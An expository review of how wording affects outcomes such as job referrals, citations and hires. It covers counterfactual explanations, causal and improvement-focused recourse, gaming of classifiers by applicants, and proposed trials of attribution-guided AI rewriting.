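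If the data doesn't include experience, it can't show whether "excited" itself raises anyone's chance. The bottom row of the table would have the same totals if the word raised everyone's chance from 28 to 52 percent. Kaddour and colleagues point out that a causal graph in which slippery pavement causes rain can fit the sprinkler data as well as a sensible one. Choosing between such graphs takes outside knowledge or an experiment.

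A classifier given each applicant's experience as an input would predict 60 or 20 percent, and the word "excited" would not change its prediction. Real requests often mention some experience, so the word may add less to the predictions of a classifier trained on whole texts. It remains useful to the extent that the rest of the text leaves experience out.

### When the wording does have an effect

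The table adds an arrow from wording to success. It shows what an accurate classifier would predict if the word changed people's real chances in different ways. The prediction without the word is 28 percent in every case.

| Real effect of adding "excited" | Prediction with the word | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 24 points |
| 10 points up for everyone | 62% | 34 points |
| 10 points down for everyone | 42% | 14 points |
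| 10 points up for experienced applicants only | 60% | 32 points |

When the word has the same effect on everyone, the predicted gain is 24 points too high because of who uses the word. If adding the word lowers everyone's real chance by 10 points, the prediction still rises by 14. That increase is too small to flip the label, but a program that combines several edits would count it as progress.

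If the word helps only experienced applicants, perhaps because readers distrust enthusiasm from beginners, the average effect is 5 points, which is wrong for both groups. *When do Words Matter?* (2018) therefore estimates how changing a single word in a particular sentence affects readers' perceptions.

### Changing the input or changing the situation

Algorithmic recourse is the study of how people can reverse an unfavorable decision by an automated system. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between asking what profile a lender would have approved and asking what actions would have given a rejected applicant that profile. A counterfactual explanation answers the first question and requires only the model. Answering the second requires causal knowledge, because changing one thing can change others. For example, a new job may raise an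 applicant's income but also reset their time with their current employer. Most of the more than 50 papers in the survey deal only with profiles.

Causal recourse takes these side effects into account, but its goal is still a better prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose aiming for the real outcome instead. The three approaches differ in what they search for, where x is the person's current situation and t is the required probability:

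counterfactual explanation: the closest x′ with prediction(x′) = success

causal recourse: the cheapest action a with P(prediction = success | x, do(a)) ≥ t

improvement-focused recourse: the cheapest action a with P(success | x, do(a)) ≥ t

For an inexperienced applicant, both counterfactual explanation and causal recourse would recommend adding "excited", because that takes the least effort. With t at 0.5, improvement-focused recourse would recommend gaining experience, because that raises the chance of success to 60 percent. This advice depends on the causal graph being correct. If experienced applicants succeeded because they were older, gaining experience wouldn't help either.

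### Gaming and improvement

An action that improves the prediction but not the outcome is called gaming, and one that improves both is called improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a classifier f encourages as the average change in the real outcome Y once people respond to f:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

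Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this may contribute more. The extra contributions are improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers just tend to contribute more. The company's data could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also be used to work out the causal graph, so designers can't avoid the causal problem.

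Miller and colleagues show that a classifier can rely on features that don't cause the outcome without encouraging gaming, because the easiest way to change such a feature may be to change its cause. For instance, if a classifier gives higher scores to applications with a detailed account of past projects, some applicants may find it easier to do a project than to invent one convincingly.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) adds that sorting visible features into causal and non-causal ones can be meaningless, because people often change visible features by changing something unseen. "Excited" might appear in an applicant's second request because a program inserted it, or because the applicant has gained experience and now writes as experienced people do. The text changes in the same way, but only the applicant who gained experience sees their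 chances rise from 20 to 60 percent.

König and colleagues tested the three kinds of advice in simulations, where they knew the true causal structure. One simulation was based on a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid, partly by their symptoms. Taking cough drops may lower such a model's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't cure an infection. In the three datasets where gaming the model was possible and worthwhile, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to the desired predictions but almost never improved the real outcome. For a programming job, these two methods recommended adding activity to the applicant's GitHub profile. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort but did make applicants qualified.

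These results come from simulations in which the causal graph was known and gaming was easy, so they don't show how often real advice leads to gaming. None of the simulations used text, although König and colleagues mention that adding certain keywords to a résumé may raise a prediction without making the applicant more capable.

König and colleagues note that even an edit useless as advice can help someone contest a decision, for example by showing that a screening model associates the person's country of origin with Covid. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) leave the true outcome out of their causal graph because they only want to explain predictions.

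### When many writers follow the same advice

If applicants who used to leave out "excited" start adding it, their requests will still succeed 28 percent of the time on average. Once n of them have switched, the success rate of requests with the word is

(260 + 0.28n) / (500 + n)

The success rate among requests with "excited" falls below 50 percent when n, the number of applicants who add the word, reaches 46. That is fewer than one in ten of those who had left it out. A classifier retrained on the new requests would then predict failure with or without "excited", which also hurts the experienced applicants who had always used it. If everyone adds the word, the rate is 40 percent and the word no longer helps predict the outcome.

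This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analyze it for classifiers that are repeatedly retrained. In their model, the recommended action depends on the classifier's weights, the effort each change takes and the features' effects on one another, but not on the action's effect on the true outcome. They propose training the classifier on data that anticipate how people will respond, and prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable classifier if those responses are weak enough. In tests on credit data, their approach gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect repayment.

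König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, measured how acceptance rates change for people who follow advice when the model is retrained on data that include them. With a model of first-year college grades, acceptance rates fell by nearly 80 percent for those who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but did not change for those who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the model the easier option, so the size of the drop is little evidence of how common the problem is.

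They also show that advice to change a real cause can stop working once people follow it. In one example, 55 percent of applicants who already have a degree are qualified. The model rejects people without a degree, who also tend to lack autonomy, a trait the model can't observe. If they earn a degree and reapply, only 18 percent of them are qualified. Once these reapplicants make up 20 percent of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

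*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) report evidence of a similar loss of meaning in online job applications since AI made tailored letters easy to write.

### What exactly does an edit change?

In the experience example, the edit only adds one word. Real edits rarely change just one thing. For example, when GPT-4o changed the first letter of a review, it also corrected the spelling. Lemberger and Saillenfest note that it is often unclear what it would mean to change one attribute of a text and keep everything else the same.

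Asking for the effect of one exact text compared with another doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) explains why, using the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description appears twice in the university's records, so there is nothing to compare. The answer would also be of little use, because the university can't give every course the same description. The instructor needs to know which features of a description raise enrollment and which of those she can change. If she teaches statistics, for example, she can make the description more direct but can't change the subject to chemistry.

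Features of language tend to occur together. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) gives the example of humor in film scripts, which often comes with optimism and positive emotion. The natural effect of humor includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The isolated effect compares texts with and without humor while everything else has the same distribution. Which effect is relevant to an editor depends on the edit. If a rewriter makes a request more cheerful whenever it adds a joke, the isolated effect of the joke will not predict the result.

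Even a randomized experiment doesn't separate the features by itself. Suppose researchers randomly assign one of four versions of a request, with these invented success rates:

| Version | Without "excited" | With "excited" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "desperate" | 30% | 35% |
| With "desperate" | 25% | 28% |

Replacing "desperate" with "excited" raises the rate from 25 to 35 percent. A trial of only those two versions would show the 10-point gain but not how much each word contributed. Testing all four combinations, with and without each word, lets us average each word's effect over the presence and absence of the other. On average, adding "excited" raises the rate by (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points, and removing "desperate" raises it by (5 + 7)/2 = 6 points.

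Longer texts have too many features for researchers to try every combination. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that researchers can usually randomize whole texts but not the features inside them. It therefore adopts Fong and Grimmer's assumption that any part of the text that affects readers but is missing from the researchers' list of features is unrelated to the features on the list. Fong and Grimmer looked for features of political candidates' biographies that affected voters' evaluations, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). If biographies that mention military service also tend to be longer, and length affects voters, length has to be on the list.

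### Assumptions that would identify a wording effect

Pryzant and colleagues study how to estimate such an effect from old texts, for example whether writing a complaint politely gets a faster reply. They distinguish the politeness a writer intends from the politeness a reader perceives, since the reader decides how quickly to reply. Their result depends on three assumptions.

1. **No hidden common cause.** The text has to contain everything that influences both the perceived politeness and the reply. This is plausible if the reader sees only the text. It fails in the experience example, where experience affects success through some route other than the wording, such as a public profile.
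2. **Agreement.** Readers perceive the property that writers intend. An applicant who means to sound excited may come across as careless.
3. **Overlap.** Texts that are otherwise alike must occur both with and without the property. If every experienced applicant wrote "excited" and no inexperienced one did, there would be nothing to compare within either group.

Researchers seldom know whether readers perceived a text as polite, so they often use a classifier to label it. Pryzant and colleagues prove that errors in these labels only shrink the estimated effect of politeness, provided that the classifier does better than chance, the effect has the same direction in every text, and the analysis adjusts for the rest of the text. If 10 percent of the "polite" labels and 10 percent of the "not polite" labels are wrong, a true effect of 10 points is estimated as 8. Without the adjustment, the estimate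 can be off by any amount.

Adjusting for the rest of the text is itself difficult, because researchers have to represent it with a limited set of numbers. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting bias:

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

σ measures how badly the representation predicts the outcome, and ν grows when texts with and without the property have little overlap. C_Y and C_D represent how much the omitted information could matter, which researchers have to judge for themselves. A more detailed representation usually lowers σ but raises ν, because knowing more about the rest of a text makes it easier to guess whether the text is polite and leaves fewer comparable texts.

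### Do counterfactual explanations mislead people?

People may take a counterfactual explanation as a statement about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with 93 people in the UK and Ireland. The participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary, and they considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant.

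One of three groups of participants heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants rated, from 0 to 100, how well each factor went along with a higher salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

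People who read the explanations recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups, though the overall effect was small. They didn't believe more strongly than the group that saw only the prediction that the factors predicted salary, so that belief can't easily explain the difference. The explanations made no significant difference to recommendations about getting a degree or choosing between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

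In a second experiment with 271 people, half of each group also read a warning that correlation doesn't imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the warning included a note that the explanations described correlations, not what causes higher salaries. With the warning, their recommendations were no longer significantly stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

The warning appeared in the instructions and again just before the questions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would still work a week later. It also lowered the ratings for almost all the factors. A general warning can make people more cautious, but it can't help them tell a plausible cause, such as a degree, from an implausible one, such as an office plant. Recommendations measure causal belief only indirectly, since some participants may have felt they were supposed to use the explanation.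 None of the explanations concerned wording, where people may have weaker beliefs to begin with. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar subjects.

### A predictive edit as a hypothesis

Label-flipping edits can still be a useful source of ideas. A classifier can compare thousands of phrases in old requests, and some that predict success may do so because readers respond to them. Nobody could test every phrase in an experiment, so a short list of candidates is valuable even if many of them turn out to be wrong.

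A classifier ranks phrases by how well they predict success, and the best predictors may be the most confounded. To reduce this problem, Wibisono and Wang first estimate each course's enrollment from its content and circumstances, then look for features of style that explain the difference between the estimate and the actual number. For the requests, this would mean subtracting 60 percent from the success rate of experienced applicants and 20 percent from that of the others. The average remainder is zero with or without "excited", so the word would not be selected. The adjustment works only for recorded confounders, and Wibisono and Wang treat the features they find as candidates for further validation.

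Researchers can then test a candidate in a randomized trial. They could add "excited" to half of the new requests, chosen by coin toss, so that experienced applicants would be about equally common in both halves. In the original example, about 40 percent of each half would succeed. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 62 requests per version to detect a rise from 28 to 52 percent, but about 385 to detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent. If a small trial shows no effect, that is good evidence against the classifier's 24-point increase, but the word might still raise the success rate by 5 or 10 points.

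## What is known about edited texts and real outcomes?

No published study seems to have made attribution-guided edits to real texts and then measured what happened to the people who sent them. One study used attribution scores to help rewrite requests for job referrals, but measured only a model's predictions. Another revised research papers and asked readers which version they preferred. Several studies measured what people did, such as clicking on a headline or hiring an applicant, but they tested other kinds of wording.

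### Requests for job referrals

In a job referral, an employee recommends an applicant to their employer. In *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers*, Chu and Huang (2025) studied requests for referrals on Blind, an anonymous forum used mostly by technology workers. They collected 17,542 posts and 27,150 comments from 2024, and about 80 percent of the posts were requests. They counted a request as successful if at least one comment offered a referral, such as by inviting the applicant to send a private message. By that measure, 54 percent of requests failed. They could not see whether the offers led to referrals.

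They trained three predictors of success on requests posted before late September and tested them on later ones. The best applied logistic regression to the output of a sentence transformer, a small language model that turns a text into 768 numbers. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful request scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, was 0.681. Guessing gives 0.5. A model based on counts of words and word pairs reached 0.647, and one with hand-picked features such as gratitude, urgency and desperation reached 0.576. The best model labeled 63 percent of requests correctly, while always predicting failure would be right for about 54 percent.

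Before training the predictor, Chu and Huang replaced details such as job roles and locations with placeholders so that it could not rely on them. They argue that its predictions therefore mainly reflect writing quality. But the employees who answered the posts saw those details. If strong applicants also write differently, hiding their credentials makes the predictor rely more on wording that correlates with those credentials, as "excited" did with experience in the earlier example.

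GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, then rewrote the requests. In the basic version, it received only general instructions. In the full version, it also received five successful requests on similar subjects as examples. Each example's predicted success had to be at least halfway between that of the request being rewritten and the highest available. For a request at 0.40 and a maximum of 0.80, each example would need at least 0.60.

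The full version also rated the whole request, its title and each sentence as strong, moderate or weak. The program rated each sentence by summing its tokens' integrated gradients and dividing by the total for the request. The model's prompt included an instruction to keep strong sentences and replace weak ones. The table gives the average predicted probability of success, with the requests split at the median of their original predictions.

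| Version | Weaker half | Stronger half | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.392 | 0.607 | 0.499 |
| Basic rewrite | 0.426 | 0.572 | 0.499 |
| With examples and ratings | 0.447 | 0.608 | 0.527 |
| With examples only | 0.446 | 0.604 | 0.525 |

The ratings added 0.001 for the weaker requests and 0.004 for the stronger ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement over the basic rewrite came from the examples. Chu and Huang did not test the ratings without the examples, where they might have helped more.

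The program divides each sentence's attribution score by the total, which may also limit the value of its ratings. If one sentence scores +0.3 and another scores −0.5, the total is −0.2 and their shares are −1.5 and 2.5. The sentence that lowers the prediction then has the larger share, so it will look better unless the program corrects for the sign.

The basic rewrite raised the average prediction for the weaker half of the requests by 3.4 points and lowered it for the stronger half by about as much, so the overall average did not change. This would happen if the model rewrote every request in a similar style, because the predictions would all move towards the middle. The full rewrite raised the overall average by 2.8 points, but the predictor had helped to choose the examples, and Chu and Huang warn that this may amplify its quirks. Even after the full rewrite, the weaker half averaged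 below 0.5, so the predicted label for a typical weak request was still failure.

Chu and Huang neither posted the rewritten requests nor had anyone read them. They acknowledge that higher predictions may not lead to more referrals, and present the method as an inexpensive way to find changes worth testing on real users.

### Research papers that readers preferred

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, asked people to judge machine learning papers that a program had revised to raise their predicted impact. The program doesn't use attribution scores. Instead, a language model proposes a list of review criteria, another scores each paper on them, and a regression uses the scores to predict the paper's citations twelve months after it appears. The program then revises the list and repeats the process to find the criteria that best predict citations.

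The data covered 26,707 papers submitted to two leading conferences. Zhao and colleagues counted only "influential" citations, which engage substantially with the cited paper. Papers received 2.07 of these on average. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, the predictions were off by an average of 1.92 citations. The error was about 2.65 for a predictor based on text embeddings, about 5.0 for one based on human reviewers' scores, and 5.3 for predicting the average for every paper.

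These figures are hard to reconcile. If the test papers also averaged 2.07 citations, predicting zero for all of them would give an error of 2.07, only slightly worse than o3's. Predicting the average for all of them could not give an error above 4.14, because no paper can fall short of the average by more than 2.07 and the total shortfall equals the total excess. The test papers may therefore have had more citations than the rest, which would make the predictor look better than this comparison suggests.

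A language model revises a paper by editing short passages and getting a new score, for up to 120 rounds. Its instructions forbid changes to the results, and the program blocks edits to tables. The score is a plain average over the criteria, not the predicted number of citations. With o3, the score rose by 3.33 points for papers near the acceptance threshold, 2.98 for clear rejections and 1.67 for clear acceptances. When the program revised papers without the criteria, the gains were 1.24, 1.21 and 1.02. But the final scores were based on the same criteria, which gave the version that used them an advantage.

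The human evaluation is better evidence. Researchers and engineers with machine learning experience compared 364 original papers with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 cases, or 79 percent. Of the individual votes, 74 percent favored the revision.

Readers evidently preferred the revised papers, but the study doesn't show that the citation criteria were the reason. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare those papers with versions from a language model asked only to improve the writing. They also didn't measure whether the revised papers received more citations, and someone may find a paper clearer but still have no reason to cite it.

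### Two tweets by the same author

In *The effect of wording on message propagation*, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) compared retweets for pairs of tweets in which the same person linked to the same page in different words, so the author and the topic could not explain a difference. They used only pairs posted within 12 hours by authors with more than 5,000 followers, because identical tweets posted under those conditions received similar numbers of retweets. After dropping the pairs with the most similar wording, they kept those with the largest differences in retweets, which left 11,404 pairs.

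People guessing which of two tweets had done better were right 61.3 percent of the time on average. A classifier trained on such pairs was right about 66 percent of the time, so wording gives some information about a tweet's success.

Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on 20,000 unmatched tweets, half of them among the most retweeted in a large collection and half among the least. It told the two groups apart with 98.8 percent accuracy. On the matched pairs, it picked the better tweet only about 55 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50 percent. Some of the drop occurs because extreme cases are easier to tell apart, but the classifier trained on matched pairs did about ten points better on the same task with roughly half as many training examples.

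Chu and Huang's predictor is more like the classifier trained on unmatched tweets, because it learned from requests by different people. Its AUROC of 0.681 measures how well it ranks those requests. To guide edits, it would have to rank two versions of one person's request, and it may be much worse at that.

The tweets that got more retweets tended to be longer, contain more nouns and verbs, and include requests to share them. Authors tended to add "you" and mentions of other users to their second tweets, although neither was associated with more retweets. The study is not an experiment, because the authors chose when and how to reword their tweets. An author may have posted a second version because the story had developed, for example.

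### Headline experiments

News sites test wording by randomly assigning readers different headlines for the same article. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) analyzed thousands of these A/B tests from the media site Upworthy. They found that wording affected how many people clicked, but that earlier research and industry advice were not always a reliable guide to which features would help.

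In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) come closest to using a predictive model as a source of ideas for experiments. They combined machine learning, a language model and psychology experiments to produce hypotheses from more than 60,000 headlines in over 32,000 A/B tests. They then tested some of them on separate data from 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

Describing physical reactions increased engagement, while focusing on the positive side of human behavior decreased it. References to videos and other multimedia increased engagement in one setting and decreased it in the other. An edit that increases engagement on one site may therefore decrease it on another, even if the hypothesis behind the edit came from many experiments.

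These studies show that wording can change what readers do, but neither used attribution scores to choose what to edit. The A/B tests randomized whole headlines, so other features that often accompany physical reactions may explain some of the measured effect.

### Writing help for job seekers

The largest trial of writing help, *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), measured whether jobseekers were hired. In June and July 2021, the researchers randomly divided 480,948 people joining an online job market into two groups. While writing their résumés, one group had a tool that underlined errors in spelling, grammar and word use and suggested corrections. The analysis covers the 194,700 people who finished a résumé and got the platform's approval. The tool did not affect how many people reached that stage.

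Employers hired 3.09 percent of the control group within a month. The rate was 0.25 percentage points higher for people with the tool, an 8 percent increase (confidence interval: 3 to 13 percent). The published version, by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), also reports an 8 percent increase.

Employers gave both groups an average rating of about 8.84 out of 10. If the tool had made weak applicants look better than they were, employers should have been disappointed with them. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers judge applicants. The researchers could not measure whether the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants.

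The tool corrected general writing errors without using attribution scores or a model of hiring. The trial doesn't show which corrections mattered. On average, the tool raised the share of correctly spelled words by only about 0.09 percentage points, from 96.4 percent, but it had larger effects on some other errors, such as commonly confused words.

In the control group, employers also hired a smaller share of applicants with no spelling mistakes than of those with a few, probably because the résumés without errors were very short. A classifier trained on these records might therefore score a résumé higher after a bad edit, such as adding a typo.

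### When polished applications become cheap

The résumé trial took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model scored about 1.6 million of them, including all those from before the release, on a scale from 0 to 18. The score depended mainly on how closely an application addressed the job.

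Before ChatGPT, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67. By 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. The average tailoring score was 5.2 before ChatGPT, but applications written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9, so a high score had become easy to get.

In the earlier period, employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job, although time spent on the application still did. Among applications written with the AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average.

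Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers in this simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than in the market before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These percentages are estimates from an economic model rather than observed changes in hiring.

Cui and colleagues compared workers on the same site with and without access to the AI tool when it launched in April 2023. Access made cover letters more tailored. It also seemed to raise a worker's chance of being contacted by an employer by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5 percent. That second result assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and it does not hold under small departures from that assumption.

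The link between tailoring a letter and being contacted weakened by 52 percent overall, by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it. Workers who still tailored their own letters therefore benefited less from doing so. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores based on past work, which may make it harder for newcomers to find a job.

A trial of label-flipping edits with a few hundred users could therefore find a real benefit that disappears when everyone has the program.

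### A trial of attribution-guided edits

A decisive trial could build on Chu and Huang's program. A language model would prepare three rewrites of each request, and the applicant would post a randomly chosen version:

| Version | What the language model may change |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing |
| Attribution-guided | The sentences with the worst attribution scores |
| Randomly placed | The same number of sentences, chosen at random |
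| Unguided | Any sentence |

The same language model should write all the rewrites, with prompts that differ only in where they allow changes. If the predictor is used to pick the best of several attempts for one kind of rewrite, it has to be used that way for every kind, because picking the best attempt raises predicted success by itself. Applicants should check every version for false claims before the draw, because a rewrite might otherwise succeed by including experience the applicant doesn't have.

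If the unguided rewrites bring more referrals than the originals, general polishing helps. Attribution scores are useful only if the rewrites they guide bring more referrals than both the randomly placed rewrites and the unguided ones. If the unguided rewrites do just as well, an applicant could skip the scores and let the language model choose what to change. The researchers should also record the predicted success of every version. If attribution-guided edits raise the predictions more than random edits do but bring no more referrals, the scores are only helping the program exploit the predictor's flaws.

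In short texts, randomly placed edits often overlap with those guided by attribution. If a request has six sentences and attribution marks two, two sentences drawn at random will include at least one of the marked ones 60 percent of the time. The two kinds of rewrite would then often be similar, and a real benefit of attribution would be harder to detect. Longer requests reduce the overlap.

The main outcome should be an actual referral, which researchers can confirm by asking the applicants afterwards. Comments that offer a referral are easier to count, and Chu and Huang's figures for them give a rough idea of the trial's size. The predictor suggests that the rewrites would raise the success rate of weaker requests from 39.2 to 44.7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial would need about 1,260 requests per version.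 Correcting for three comparisons raises this to about 1,680 per version, or 6,720 for all four. The forum had about 7,000 weaker requests in 37 weeks, so the trial would be feasible only if nearly everyone took part.

Detecting the benefit of attribution could take far more requests. If the ratings really add only 0.1 percentage points, the difference between 0.446 and 0.447 in Chu and Huang's results, comparing versions with and without them would take nearly four million requests per version. A trial on the forum could still rule out a large benefit, since 3,500 requests per version would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 points.

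Some applicants will refuse to post the version they are assigned. The researchers should still count them in their assigned group, because people who accept an edit may differ from those who refuse. If only half accept, the average effect halves and the trial needs about four times as many requests.

Applicants also compete for the same employees' attention, so an edited request may succeed by taking a referral from someone else. To measure this, the researchers could also randomize by week, offering rewrites to 10 percent of applicants in some weeks and 80 percent in others. If the edits only move referrals between applicants, about the same share of all requests will succeed in both kinds of week.
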